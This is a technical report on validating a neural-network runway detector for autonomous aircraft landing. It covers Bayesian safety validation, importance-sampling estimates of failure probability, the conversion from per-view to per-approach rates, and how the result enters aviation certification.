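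Failures during landing differ in how much harm they do, which weakens the case for using likelihood alone to decide how to spend a limited number of tests. At 100 knots, an aircraft that loses its camera-based position estimate 3 nautical miles from the aiming point has about 108 seconds before it gets there, compared with 18 seconds at half a nautical mile. A failure that occurs on 1 in 1,000 approaches and makes the aircraft climb away and try again may be much less important than one that occurs on 1 in a million and causes a crash. BSV would report the first as the most likely failure and might not test the second.

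How long the search takes to reach a rare condition depends heavily on $\alpha$. The likelihood of 7 degrees relative to 3 degrees is $e^{-32}$, or about 1 in 80 trillion. With the same uncertainties as points A and B, exploration would switch to 7 degrees when $\alpha t$ is about 21. Moss and colleagues ran their search on the runway detector for 333 iterations. The switch would come in iteration 22 if $\alpha$ were 1 and in iteration 213 if it were 0.1. If $\alpha$ were 0.01, the search would end long before the switch.

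With two conditions and a moderate value of $\alpha$, the fading therefore deals with much of the problem. It helps less with six conditions. Exploration would have 333 tests for the 4,096 regions in the earlier example, so it would leave most of them untested. Likelihood would then determine which regions the search tested, as well as their order.

One remedy is to include severity in the reward. Moss did this when testing software that predicts an aircraft's path for its flight management system. The reward for a failure was $100(\ln p-d)$, where $d$ becomes more negative as the failure gets worse, so a severe failure can outscore a more likely but milder one. However, the formula adds a distance to the logarithm of a probability, so the weight given to severity depends on the units. If $d$ is in metres, one extra metre of error raises the reward as much as making the failure 2.7 times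 as likely. Measuring in feet would more than triple that metre's effect on the reward. The factor of 100 also works as a bonus only when $\ln p-d$ is positive, because multiplying a negative value by 100 lowers the reward.

For a deterministic runway detector, a tester could instead weight the search by $p(x)$ times a severity score and still calculate the failure probability from $p(x)$ alone. A condition 1,000 times rarer than another but 1,000 times more harmful would then get the same weight in the search. The severity score could also reflect the importance of detecting the runway at short range, which would be better than building that importance into the operational model's distances.

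Severity scores require judging how harmful each failure would be, which is hard before the failures are known. A simpler safeguard is to set aside some tests for a search that treats all conditions as equally likely. Moss and colleagues used boundary refinement this way on an artificial problem, and 300 tests were enough to trace a complicated failure region. For a runway detector, a similar search could look for failures at low altitude and on steep paths before the likelihood-weighted search begins. The surrogate could use the results of both.

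## From found failures to a failure probability

The share of BSV's tests that fail can differ greatly from the failure probability. Moss and colleagues tried the method on an artificial problem with two conditions, whose failure region they modelled on the runway detector's. Of 999 tests, 58.5% failed, but the true failure probability, calculated from the published formulas, is about 4 in 100 million.

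Part of the gap exists because the search is designed to find failures. But 33.6% of the tests on a regular grid also failed. The failure region covers about a third of the range, but the operational model assigns it almost no probability. The share of failed tests therefore depends mostly on which conditions the tester chose. To get a failure probability, the tester has to weight each result by how often its conditions occur.

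### Weighting the tests

Importance sampling draws tests from one distribution and reweights the results so that they estimate a quantity under another. Suppose the tester draws conditions from a proposal distribution $q(x)$ instead of the operational model $p(x)$. Multiplying and dividing by $q(x)$ leaves the failure probability unchanged:

$$P_{\text{fail}}=\int p(x)\,f(x)\,dx=\int q(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,f(x)\,dx .$$

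The last expression is the average of $\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}f(x)$ over conditions drawn from $q$, so $n$ tests give the estimate

$$\hat P_{\text{fail}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,f(x_i).$$

Each test's weight is the likelihood ratio $p/q$, where $p$ is how likely the condition is in service and $q$ is how likely the tester is to draw it. If the tester draws a condition ten times as often as it occurs in service, each failure under that condition counts as a tenth of a failure.

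Suppose the conditions fall into four cells, the detector fails in the last two, and the tester draws from each cell equally often.

| Cell | Probability in service | Share of tests | Weight | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.25 | 3.6 | Success |
| 2 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.36 | Success |
| 3 | 0.009 | 0.25 | 0.036 | Failure |
| 4 | 0.001 | 0.25 | 0.004 | Failure |

Half of the tests fail, but the weighted estimate is $0.25\times0.036+0.25\times0.004=0.01$, which is correct. With 100 random tests, its standard error is about 15% of the true value. Ordinary Monte Carlo simulation, which draws from $p$ itself, has a relative standard error of $\sqrt{(1-P_{\text{fail}})/(nP_{\text{fail}})}$, or about 100% with the same number of tests. It would need roughly 4,300 tests to reduce the error to 15%.

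Importance sampling is unbiased, meaning that the average estimate over many runs equals the true probability, as long as $q$ gives some probability to every failure that can occur in service. Even then, a single run can be badly wrong. If the tester sent only 1 test in 1,000 to cell 3, about 90% of 100-test runs would miss that cell and give an estimate of around 0.001. Most of the others would give about 0.09, so hardly any run would be close to the true probability.

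The ideal proposal is proportional to $f(x)\,p(x)$, so sampling from it yields only failures, in proportion to how often they occur. Every weight then equals $P_{\text{fail}}$, so one test gives $P_{\text{fail}}$ exactly. Constructing this distribution requires already knowing $P_{\text{fail}}$, but BSV's failure sampling approximates it using the surrogate model.

### The estimate for a deterministic detector

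If the same conditions always give the same result, BSV bases its estimate on the surrogate's predictions instead of weighting the tests themselves. Moss and colleagues lay a grid of 500 by 500 points over the two conditions and calculate

$$\hat P_{\text{fail}}=\frac{\sum_i p(x_i)\,\hat g(x_i)}{\sum_i p(x_i)},$$

where $\hat g(x_i)$ is 1 if the predicted failure probability is at least 0.5, and 0 otherwise. Unlike the $\hat g$ used in the search, this one has no bonus for uncertainty.

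The formula adds up the operational probability of the predicted failure region. For the runway detector, neighbouring grid points are about 0.01 degrees and 0.01 miles apart, so the grid adds little error. Most of the error comes from the surrogate. In the four-cell example, correct predictions give a failure probability of 0.01. If the surrogate misses the failure in cell 3, the estimate drops to 0.001, and a finer grid can't correct that error.

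The estimate can be far too low even when the surrogate's overall accuracy is high. If cell 3 covered 1% of the grid, the surrogate would be right at 99% of the points and the estimate would still be ten times too low. Moss and colleagues' results show the same error. They fitted the same type of surrogate to 999 tests chosen in five ways, on the problem described at the start of this section. Latin hypercube sampling and Sobol sequences are standard ways to spread points evenly.

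| How the tests were chosen | Surrogate's agreement with the true system | Relative error in failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| Regular grid | 99.33% | 58% |
| Sobol sequence | 99.12% | 51% |
| Latin hypercube | 99.22% | 45% |
| Uniform random | 99.19% | 26% |
| BSV's search | 99.98% | 0.7% |

Of the four methods that ignore earlier results, the regular grid gave the most accurate surrogate but the least accurate failure probability. Surrogate accuracy is measured by agreement, which counts every part of the range equally, whereas almost all of the failure probability comes from the edge of the failure region closest to the likely conditions. Moving that edge a tenth of a standard deviation closer to those conditions would raise the failure probability by about 75% while changing very few of the surrogate's predictions.

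Moss and colleagues describe importance sampling as unbiased, but that doesn't carry over when the surrogate's predictions $\hat g$ replace $f$ in the sum. The result then estimates how often the surrogate predicts failure, which may differ from how often the detector fails.

*Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (2026) corrects for the difference by splitting the failure probability into two parts:

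$$P_{\text{fail}}=\mathbb{E}_p[\hat g(x)]+\mathbb{E}_p[f(x)-\hat g(x)].$$

The tester computes the first part from the surrogate's predictions alone. The second part is the surrogate's average error, which the tester estimates by weighting real test results. In the four-cell example, the first part is 0.001. Tests in cell 3 reveal a failure that the surrogate missed, which adds 0.009 and brings the total to 0.01.

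BSV would need new tests for this correction. Its surrogate normally reproduces the results it was fitted to, so comparing it with the old tests would show no error.

Another approach uses the surrogate only to decide where to test. *Two-stage Design for Failure Probability Estimation with Gaussian Process Surrogates* (2024) describes an existing method that draws a large sample from the operational model, fits a proposal distribution to the failures the surrogate predicts, and runs the real simulator on draws from that proposal. The surrogate's mistakes make the estimate less efficient but do not bias it, provided the proposal still covers every failure. But the method has no clear rule for dividing simulations between fitting the surrogate and making the estimate. Cheng and Doostan (2025), in *Langevin Bi-fidelity Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation*, also use a low-fidelity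 model to guide the proposal. They report lower errors, especially with many variables and few high-fidelity simulations.

### The estimate when results vary

For stochastic systems, whose results can vary under the same conditions, BSV weights the real results $y_i$:

$$\hat P_{\text{fail}}=\frac{\sum_i w_i y_i}{\sum_i w_i},\qquad w_i=\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}.$$

This is self-normalised importance sampling, which divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of tests. It can be biased when there are few tests, but the bias disappears as the number grows. Moss and colleagues estimate its variance as

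$$\widehat{\text{Var}}=\sum_i \bar w_i^2\,(y_i-\hat P_{\text{fail}})^2,\qquad \bar w_i=\frac{w_i}{\sum_j w_j},$$

and take 2.58 standard errors either side of the estimate as a 99% confidence interval. With 25 tests in each of the four cells, the estimate is 0.01 and the interval runs from about 0.003 to 0.017.

The interval doesn't account for failures that the search never found. If no test fails, the estimate and every term in the variance are zero, so the interval runs from 0 to 0. This doesn't justify 99% confidence that the detector never fails.

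The sum of the weights also has to represent all conditions, including those where the detector succeeds. This causes a problem if failure sampling draws only from predicted failures. In the four-cell example, suppose the tester spreads eight tests evenly and failure sampling draws four more from cells 3 and 4, each with a weight of 0.01. The failures then have a total weight of 0.12 out of 8.04, so the estimated failure probability is 0.015 instead of 0.01.

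Running more tests in the same proportions wouldn't remove this error. The tester can avoid it by calculating every weight from the average of all the proposal distributions in use, as Helal and Elvira (2025) do in *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability*.

Moss and colleagues tested the stochastic version on a simulated agent that moves along a line and has to stop near the origin. The agent's position readings are noisy but are clearest near a light some distance away. For a rare type of failure, 100,000 draws from the operational model gave a reference failure probability of 0.00041. This value has a standard error of about 16% because only 41 draws failed. About 9% of BSV's tests failed. Moss and colleagues report that BSV's estimate was stable and that it varied less than the direct sampling estimate, even though BSV used fewer tests.

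For a more common failure, with a probability of 0.15, BSV did about as well as direct sampling. The problem shows that BSV can find rare random failures, but it gives little evidence about harder cases because it has only one condition, the starting position.

### Comparison with other estimators

Moss and colleagues also compared BSV with ordinary Monte Carlo simulation and population Monte Carlo on three artificial problems. Population Monte Carlo starts with draws from the operational model and gradually shifts its sampling towards the failures it finds. Each Monte Carlo method used 252,500 tests per run, with three runs per problem. BSV reached a lower error with fewer than 1,000 tests on every problem, and with closer to 100 on two of them.

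Ordinary Monte Carlo produced no estimate for the problem with a failure probability of about 4 in 100 million, because 252,500 draws would contain only 0.01 failures on average.

The comparison favours BSV because all three problems have two conditions and clear failure regions. Such problems suit BSV's surrogate model, which assumes that nearby points behave alike. Monte Carlo simulation doesn't rely on that assumption. Even so, needing over 99% fewer tests is a large advantage when each test requires a rendered image.

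BSV had less of an advantage over evenly spread tests on the problem with three curved failure regions. After 999 tests, its error was 0.1%, compared with 0.3% for a regular grid and 0.8% for a Sobol sequence. Moss and colleagues call BSV and the Sobol sequence comparable here, though BSV's estimate was more stable. Under the published formulas, the failure probability for this problem is about 9%. Failures this common lie close to likely conditions, so evenly spread tests can map the important ones without a targeted search, and BSV's search is most useful when failures are rarer.

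### Adding more conditions

A grid with 500 values for each of six conditions would have about $1.6\times10^{16}$ points. Evaluating them all at a million predictions per second would take about 500 years.

Instead of using a grid, the tester can draw conditions at random from the operational model and apply the surrogate to them. For a predicted failure probability of 1 in 10,000, 100 million draws would give about 10,000 predicted failures and a relative sampling error of about 1%, however many conditions there are.

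The surrogate is the harder problem, because it needs many more tests to cover six conditions than two. A Gaussian process fitted to 100,000 tests needs a matrix with 10 billion entries, which take up about 80 gigabytes at standard precision. Inverting that matrix would take about a million times as long as inverting the matrix for 1,000 tests.

Recent methods for problems with many variables avoid this by adapting the proposal distribution directly. *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals* (Kruse, Schlichting and Kochenderfer, 2025) builds the proposal from several bell-shaped clusters. In 200 dimensions, describing how every pair of variables varies together takes 20,100 numbers per cluster, which are hard to estimate from limited data. The paper's low-rank version needs only about 1,600 because it describes each cluster's spread along eight directions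 and treats the remaining variation as uniform noise.

The version that needed the fewest simulations draws 10,000 samples, fits the clusters to the 20% closest to failure, and repeats. The table shows the results over 50 trials. The last column gives the spread ordinary Monte Carlo would have with the same number of simulations.

| Problem | Variables | Simulations | Average error | Spread across trials | Monte Carlo spread |
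|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four failure regions | 40 | 30,000 | −2.4% | 1.8% | 19% |
| Four failure regions | 60 | 30,000 | +0.1% | 2.7% | 19% |
| Oscillator | 100 | 30,000 | −1.2% | 2.4% | 19% |
| Oscillator | 200 | 30,000 | +0.4% | 3.1% | 19% |
| F-16 fighter | 202 | 69,000 | −49% | 62% | 15% |

The true failure probabilities are all between 6 and 10 in 10,000. The first four results are excellent. The method did worst on the most realistic problem, in which a system has to pull an F-16 out of a dive while errors build up in its roll and pitch sensors. The system fails if the aircraft hits the ground or stalls. The average estimate was only half the true value, and ordinary Monte Carlo would have been more reliable with the same number of simulations. Using full clusters gave even worse results, finding only the stalls and producing estimates close to zero.

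Helal and Elvira combine importance sampling with subset simulation, which the Munich team used for automatic landing. They tested problems with 5 to 100 variables and a true failure probability of 0.000233. They ran 15,000 simulations per round for seven to nine rounds, or 105,000 to 135,000 in total. Their average estimate was 0.000230 with 20 variables and 0.000213, about 9% too low, with 80. An older combination of the same two techniques gave an estimate about 40 million times too low with 80 variables. However, the boundary between success and failure in this test is flat, and a neural network's boundary is likely to be much more complex.

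Describing a single runway view might take ten variables, compared with 200 in the F-16 problem, where many of the variables represent disturbances at successive moments. Rendering 30,000 images at one per second would take about eight hours, which is practical. The bigger obstacle is that both methods, like ordinary subset simulation, need more than a pass or fail from each test, so they would have to use the detector's confidence score.

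### A guaranteed upper bound

An estimate can be close to the truth without the tester being able to prove it. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, derive an upper bound that holds with a chosen confidence for a limited number of tests. They draw a fraction $\alpha$ of the tests from a distribution aimed at predicted failures and the rest from the operational model, so no weight can exceed $W=1/(1-\alpha)$. If $\bar Z$ and $\hat V$ are the mean and variance of the weighted results, then with probability at least $1-\beta$,

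$$P_{\text{fail}}\le\bar Z+\sqrt{\frac{2\hat V\ln(2/\beta)}{n}}+\frac{7W\ln(2/\beta)}{3(n-1)}.$$

A Gaussian process predicts where failures lie, but the bound uses only real test results. If the predictions are poor, the bound is looser but still valid.

Dietrich and colleagues tried the new bound on a simulated four-rotor drone with 12 variables and a failure probability of about 0.0137. With a million tests, $\alpha=0.15$ and a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, the bound was 0.0138, compared with 0.0143 for the standard bound from ordinary random sampling. In a simpler test with two cars, the new bound also approached the true value faster than the standard one as the number of tests grew.

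The last term is a serious limitation for a runway detector. At 95% confidence with $\alpha=0.15$, it is about 1% for 999 tests, so the bound can't be lower than that even if every test succeeds. Using this bound to show that the failure probability is below 1 in 10,000 would take at least 100,000 tests. The $3/n$ rule would require only 30,000 failure-free draws from the operational model. Ordinary random sampling gives the stronger guarantee when the detector never fails in testing.

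### Combining frequency with local robustness

*Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* avoids a surrogate by testing the network in many small cells. For each cell $i$, the program estimates the probability $O_i$ that an input falls there and the share $\lambda_i$ of inputs in the cell that the network gets wrong. The overall failure probability is then

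$$P_{\text{fail}}=\sum_i O_i\,\lambda_i .$$

This works like the four-cell example, except that a cell can fail partially. If the network gets 20% of the inputs wrong in a cell with a probability of 0.01, the cell adds 0.002 to the failure probability. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* explains that the method needs the share of inputs the network gets wrong because many robustness tests only check whether any nearby input causes an error, not how often errors occur.

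The 2021 study first tried the method on points in a square divided into 62,500 cells. It estimated an error probability of 0.49%, with a 97.5% upper bound that was almost the same. But the network got 1.8% of the test set wrong. The estimate and the test error should be close if the test set follows the operational profile, as the method assumes. A gap this large could come from a small test set or from an assumption that doesn't hold, and the upper bound doesn't account for a failed assumption.

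Another assumption is that, in a cell with no labelled data, the network's most common answer is correct. If the network is wrong about most of the cell, the program counts those mistakes as successes. A simulator avoids this problem for runway detection because the runway's position in the simulation is already known.

The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of variables. For CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the researchers compressed each image to 16 numbers and tested only the 23,000 most probable cells. Testing these one after another would take about 43 hours, at 6.74 seconds per cell. The estimated error probability was 23%, compared with 8.5% on the test set.

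For the untested cells, the paper suggests assuming either that the network always fails or that it fails at an average rate. If the tested cells cover 99% of the probability, the more cautious assumption, that it always fails, adds 1 percentage point to the estimated failure probability. That is 100 times the notional limit of 1 in 10,000 for a runway detector. Assuming an average rate would add much less, but the tester would have no evidence that the rate applies to untested conditions.

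## What the search found in one runway detector

Moss and colleagues could compare BSV's estimate with a known answer on artificial problems. Nobody knows the true failure probability of Xwing's prototype runway detector, so BSV's estimate there needs other evidence to support it.

### 999 simulated views

Moss and colleagues ran BSV on the detector for 333 iterations, or 999 simulated views, varying only the glide slope angle and the distance. The detector missed the runway in 571 views (57%). The failures fell into several separate regions. BSV estimated the failure probability at 0.0058, or about 1 view in 170.

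The search concentrated on predicted failures but still covered the rest of the range fairly well. It scored 0.68 on a 0-to-1 scale of how evenly the tests cover the range, compared with 0.77 for a regular grid of the same size on the artificial problems.

The most likely failure had a likelihood of 0.02, which is a probability density per degree and per nautical mile rather than a 2% chance. The density peaks at about 0.64, for a 3-degree path at the runway. If the most likely failure was also on a 3-degree path, a density of 0.02 would put it about 2.6 miles out. In a similar example from Durand's 2023 talk, the most likely failure was 3 miles out on a normal path.

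This likelihood allows a rough check of the estimate. If the search found the most likely failure, all other failures lie in conditions that are no more likely. Those conditions make up about 3% of the operational model, so the failure probability would be at most about 3%. The estimate of 0.58% is well below that.

The estimate settled after just over 400 tests, which shows that later tests barely changed the predicted failure region in likely approach conditions. But an estimate can also be stable because the search keeps missing the same failures. For example, a patch 0.1 degrees wide and 0.1 miles long, centred on a 3-degree path 1 mile from the runway, covers only 0.04% of the search range, so 999 evenly spread tests would put less than one test in it on average. Yet it contains about 0.4% of the views in the operational model. If the detector failed throughout that patch and the surrogate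 didn't predict it, the true failure probability would be about 1% instead of 0.58%. The search runs more tests in likely conditions like these, which reduces the chance of such a miss but doesn't rule it out.

The best evidence of BSV's accuracy is its 0.7% error on the artificial problem whose failure region resembles the detector's. However, that problem has a single failure region with a smooth edge, while the search found several for the detector.

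### What random sampling would have shown

If Moss and colleagues had drawn 999 views at random from the operational model, they would have expected only about 6 failures. An engineer would learn much less from 6 examples than from 571, and the estimated failure rate would have a relative standard error of about 41%.

A larger random sample would still have been a useful check. At a failure probability of 0.0058, about 10,000 random views would contain around 58 failures and give a relative standard error of 13%. Testing them would take less than three hours at one image per second. The paper describes ordinary Monte Carlo simulation as too computationally demanding for the runway detector, but this check would need far fewer than the 252,500 tests per run that the simulation needed on the artificial problems.

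Random sampling would also have shown that this detector fails more often than 1 view in 10,000. At that rate, 999 random views would contain 0.1 failures on average, so 6 failures would be very strong evidence that the true rate is higher. BSV's efficiency matters more for a detector that fails less often, because estimating a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 to within 13% would take almost 600,000 random views, or about a week at one image per second.

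### Missing a requirement of 1 in 10,000

Durand and colleagues use the runway detector to show how a developer could act on a BSV result. Their notional hazard analysis allows the detector to fail to detect the runway on at most 1 in 10,000 approaches. They estimate the failure probability at 0.0058, which is 58 times that limit.

The requirement is an example, not a figure set by a regulator. In his talk, Durand used a limit of 1 failure in 100,000 approaches and an estimated failure probability of 5%, which is 5,000 times that limit.

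The figure 0.0058 appears in both papers, which is odd. Durand and colleagues used a narrower distribution for the angle and a wider one for distance, and they stopped after 33 iterations, or 99 tests. These differences don't explain the match and, if anything, make it more surprising.

Suppose the detector failed on every view beyond 2.8 miles and nowhere else. Its failure probability would be about 0.58% under the earlier operational model but about 6% under the later one. If it instead failed only above 4.26 degrees, the probability would again be about 0.58% under the earlier model but roughly 1 in 80,000 under the later one. A mixture of distant and steep failures could produce the same total under both models, but only by coincidence.

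The shorter run doesn't explain the matching numbers either, since the original estimate took more than 400 tests to settle. A missing digit is also unlikely, because the later paper says the run stopped early on purpose, "for the sake of the example". The simplest explanation is that the later paper reused the earlier number, though neither paper says so. It is safest to treat 0.0058 as one result, not as two that confirm each other.

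### Using the detector only near the runway

Durand and colleagues suggest that the developer could switch the detector on only within 2 nautical miles of the runway, which they say would meet the requirement. The new failure probability is conditional on the view being inside the smaller domain:

$$P(\text{fail}\mid d\le 2)=\frac{P(\text{fail and } d\le 2)}{P(d\le 2)} .$$

Under the operational model, about 8,240 of every 10,000 views are within 2 miles. At a failure probability of 0.0058, the detector would miss the runway in 58 of the 10,000. For the failure probability within 2 miles to be below 1 in 10,000, no more than 0.8 of those 58 misses could occur there, so almost 99% would have to occur farther out. If 5 occurred within 2 miles, the failure probability there would be 5 in 8,240, about six times the limit.

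The cut-off helps only because most of the failures occur far from the runway. If all 58 had occurred within 2 miles of it, removing the distant views would have raised the failure probability from 0.58% to 0.70%.

The paper doesn't give a new estimate for the smaller domain, and its claim depends on rare conditions that 99 tests may not have mapped well. Suppose the only failures left within 2 miles are on steep approaches. To meet the limit, the detector would have to work at angles up to about 4.1 degrees under the paper's operational model, or about 4.9 degrees with the wider spread of angles in the BSV study. The developer should therefore run BSV again on the smaller domain, especially after using the first results to choose the cut-off.

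The restriction also leaves less time to use the camera during an approach. At 100 knots, an aircraft reaches the runway 72 seconds after it passes the 2-mile point, compared with 144 seconds from 4 miles. The aircraft needs another source of position until the camera takes over, and there is then half as long to compare the two position estimates.

The developer could also improve the detector. In his talk, Durand suggested training it on the failures that BSV finds. The paper by Durand and colleagues instead recommends that the certification team withhold the failed examples and tell the developers only what the failures have in common, for instance that the detector misses distant runways in haze. Otherwise the detector could learn those particular images without getting better at similar ones. Withholding the examples makes the next BSV result more trustworthy, but it gives the developers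 less to work with.

The paper's remaining suggestion is to check the simulator and the surrogate in flight, which could change the estimate but wouldn't make the detector fail less often.

### From one view to a whole approach

BSV's estimate of 0.0058 is per view, but the requirement of 1 in 10,000 is per approach, so the two are not directly comparable. The factor of 58 between them would be right if each approach contained one view, or if every view in an approach had the same outcome.

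Suppose an approach has 100 views, each with a 0.58% chance of a misdetection. If all 100 share the same outcome, the chance of at least one misdetection is still 0.58%. If they are independent, it is

$$1-(1-0.0058)^{100}\approx 44\% .$$

That is 4,400 times the limit. But one missed image in 100 would probably do no harm, so counting every approach with a single miss as a failure is too strict. If "runway not detected" instead means that the detector misses the runway in all 100 images, a failure would practically never happen, assuming the misses are independent.

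A more useful definition might be five misses in a row, which would last about 7 seconds if the 100 views were spread over an approach from 4 miles at 100 knots. The result then depends on persistence, meaning how likely one miss is to follow another. The table uses a simple model in which a run of misses is equally likely to end at every view. The failure probability per view is 0.58% in every row.

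| Average length of a run of misses | Chance of at least one miss | Chance of five or more in a row |
|---|---|---|
| About 1 view (independent) | 44% | Less than 1 in a billion |
| 2 views | 26% | 1.7% |
| 10 views | 6.2% | 3.9% |
| 50 views | 1.7% | 1.5% |
| The whole approach | 0.58% | 0.58% |

As persistence increases, fewer approaches contain a miss, but the misses last longer. The chance of five misses in a row is highest at intermediate persistence. That chance meets the requirement only in the first row, which assumes that misses are independent. This assumption is unrealistic because consecutive images show nearly the same scene.

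The same problem occurs in automated driving. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) studied an automated vehicle following another vehicle. Detecting the vehicle ahead more often reduced collisions, but only up to a detection rate of about 75%. The length of the gaps between detections had a much larger effect, and the automated vehicle could avoid a collision even with a low detection rate if the gaps were short.

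*The missing link* (2021) proposes a "linking expression", a formula that bounds the probability of a dangerous sequence of errors using the probabilities of error patterns in single images. One of its examples is a car that repeatedly misjudges an oncoming vehicle's position, gets the vehicle's speed wrong and turns left in front of it. The expression can differ between conditions, because errors may last longer in some than in others. For a runway detector, a miss caused by sensor noise might last for one image, while a miss caused by low sun could last for most of the approach.

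BSV's operational model can't supply this link because it treats each view as a separate draw. In a real approach, the aircraft passes through every distance in turn. If the detector always misses the runway beyond 2.6 miles on a normal path, every approach from 4 miles starts with a long run of misses. Nearly 100% of approaches would then contain a misdetection, compared with 44% for independent views. Those early misses may be harmless, so the requirement also has to specify the distance by which the aircraft needs a detection.

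A proper conversion would simulate whole approaches by sampling realistic flight paths, rendering the images along each one and running them through the complete vision system. The failure probability would be the share of approaches on which the system had no usable position for longer than allowed. As a first step that needs less computation, the tester could follow each path across the surrogate's map of predicted failures, but this would leave out variation between images taken in the same conditions.

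In the complete system, the tracker could cover a short gap in detections once the detector has found the runway, but it can't help with misses at the start of an approach because it has nothing to follow yet. The health monitor can raise the loss rate, because when it rejects a low-confidence or inconsistent detection, the aircraft has no camera-based position for that image. This is usually safer than using a wrong position, but the tester has to count it as a loss.

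Balduzzi and colleagues did more of this work for Daedalean's landing system. They analysed how long the neural network's errors stay correlated and how filtering changes the position estimates. They also covered the probability of missing a runway and the mean time between interruptions of the system's lock on it. A developer would need similar measurements for Xwing's detector before comparing its failure probability with a limit per approach.

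### What nine test flights can show

Real photographs don't have the simulator's problems, but consecutive ones are just as closely related as consecutive simulated views. Durand and colleagues divided their images as follows:

| Use | Flights | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Training, real | 45 | 23,442 |
| Training, synthetic | – | 5,000 |
| Validation, real | 10 | 4,067 |
| Test, real | 9 | 3,488 |

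The flights add up to 64, though the paper prints a total of 65. A separate certification team keeps the test images from the developers, and no landing sequence has images in both the training and test sets. Both are good precautions against a detector that has memorised the test images.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) notes that, in practice, assurance of a neural network often consists mainly of evaluating it on held-out data like these. How much such an evaluation can prove depends on the number of independent examples. The performance guarantees in EASA and Daedalean's second report on *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks* (2021) explicitly require data points drawn independently from the operational space.

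If all 3,488 images were independent and the detector found the runway in every one, the $3/n$ rule would give a 95% upper bound of 0.086% per view, or about 1 in 1,160. But each flight contributed about 388 images on average. A standard formula for grouped data gives the number of independent images that would carry the same information:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho},$$

where $n$ is the number of images, $m$ is the number per flight and $\rho$ is the correlation between the outcomes of two images from the same flight. With a correlation of only 0.1, the 3,488 images are worth about 88 independent ones, and the upper bound rises to about 3.4%.

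The requirement is per approach, so it makes more sense to count approaches. If each of the nine flights contains one independent approach and none has a failure, the upper bound is the value of $p$ for which

$$(1-p)^9=0.05,$$

or about 28%. (The $3/n$ rule gives 33%, because it is less accurate for small numbers.) This is 2,800 times the limit of 1 in 10,000. It also assumes a perfect result, whereas the paper gives the detector's scores only for the validation set.

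Two flights in Daedalean's March 2021 tests in Florida included 18 approaches, according to the summary by Balduzzi and colleagues. If Xwing's test flights also averaged nine approaches each, they would contain 81, and with no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate would be about 3.6%. The real bound would be higher, since approaches on the same flight often share the same weather and may use the same runway.

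The choice of airports limits the result further. Durand and colleagues deliberately train the detector on every runway where the aircraft is expected to fly, including alternates, and call this "healthy" overfitting. This is sensible for a cargo airline with fixed routes, because the detector only needs to find runways it was trained on. But good results on those runways would be weak evidence of how it performs on an unfamiliar one, so the airline would need new data before adding an airport.

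## Where the result enters the certification of a landing aid

A failure probability is useful for certification only if there is a limit to compare it with. In aviation, that limit comes from a hazard analysis, which starts with what could go wrong for the whole aircraft and works down to parts such as the runway detector.

### From an aircraft hazard to a limit for the detector

Two documents from SAE International, a standards body, describe the usual process. ARP4761 covers safety analysis and ARP4754A covers the development of aircraft systems. Neither has legal force, but regulators often accept them as a way to comply. (There is also a newer revision, ARP4754B, which SAE International's *ARP4754B Clarification Notice* (2026) helps developers put into practice.)

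The developer lists the aircraft's functions and works out what would happen if each one were lost or gave a wrong output. The severity of a failure depends on its effect on the aircraft and the people aboard. Severity determines the failure's maximum allowed probability and the component's development assurance level, which specifies how rigorous its development must be, from A (strictest) to E. In the chart that Durand and colleagues reproduce, a catastrophic failure requires level A and may occur at most once in a billion flight hours. A hazardous failure requires level B and may occur at most once in 10 million hours, and a major failure requires level C and may occur at most once in 100,000 hours.

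Their notional analysis for an autonomous aircraft includes these entries:

| Function | Failure | Severity and level | Limit per approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provide attitude | Wrong pitch angle | Catastrophic, A | 1 in 1 billion |
| Provide heading | No heading | Catastrophic, A | 1 in 1 billion |
| Provide location | Wrong latitude | Hazardous, B | 1 in 10 million |
| Determine height above ground | No estimate | Hazardous, B | 1 in 10 million |
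| Detect the runway | Runway not detected | Major, C | 1 in 10,000 |

The detector gets the loosest limit because the aircraft has other sources of position. A fault tree traces which combinations of failures lead to a hazard. Suppose the aircraft is allowed to lose all position information on at most 1 in 10 million approaches. If satellite navigation fails on 1 in 1,000 approaches and the camera system on 1 in 10,000, and the failures are independent, both fail on 1 in 10 million, which is exactly the maximum allowed.

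The independence assumption is doubtful for a runway detector because an aircraft that has lost its other guidance may fly a less accurate path, and the detector may be more likely to miss the runway from an unusual angle. If the camera system fails on 1 in 1,000 of the approaches where satellite navigation has already failed, the aircraft loses both on 1 in a million approaches, ten times the limit. The fault tree therefore needs the camera system's failure probability on approaches flown without the other guidance, which an operational model built from all approaches would not give correctly.

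The limit of 1 in 10,000 is per approach, but the chart's limit for a major failure is 1 in 100,000 per flight hour. The two match only if flights last ten hours, with one approach each. For one-hour flights, the limit of 1 in 10,000 is ten times looser than the chart allows. The chart's limit would then be 1 in 100,000 approaches, the figure Durand used in his 2023 talk. The difference matters little in a teaching example, but a real applicant would have to justify the conversion.

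### Why requirements can't be traced to weights

Developers of conventional airborne software usually follow DO-178C, under which they link every requirement to the code that implements it, the tests of that code and the test results. A reviewer can also follow the links in reverse to find code that doesn't implement any requirement.

Suppose the health monitor is required to reject any position that jumps by more than 50 metres between images. A reviewer can find the line of code that makes this comparison and check that the developer tested it with jumps of 49 and 51 metres. Now suppose the detector is required to find the runway from 3 nautical miles in light haze. The code that runs the network mostly multiplies and adds numbers. The network's weights make it a runway detector, and with different weights the same code could run a network that recognises cats.

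Durand and colleagues explain why nobody can link those weights to requirements. There are millions of weights, and different inputs activate different subsets, so nobody can trace the effect of any single one. Engineers also don't derive the weights from physics or from a requirement, the way they derive the settings of a conventional controller. Finally, the network's intermediate layers form representations of the image that people can't interpret.

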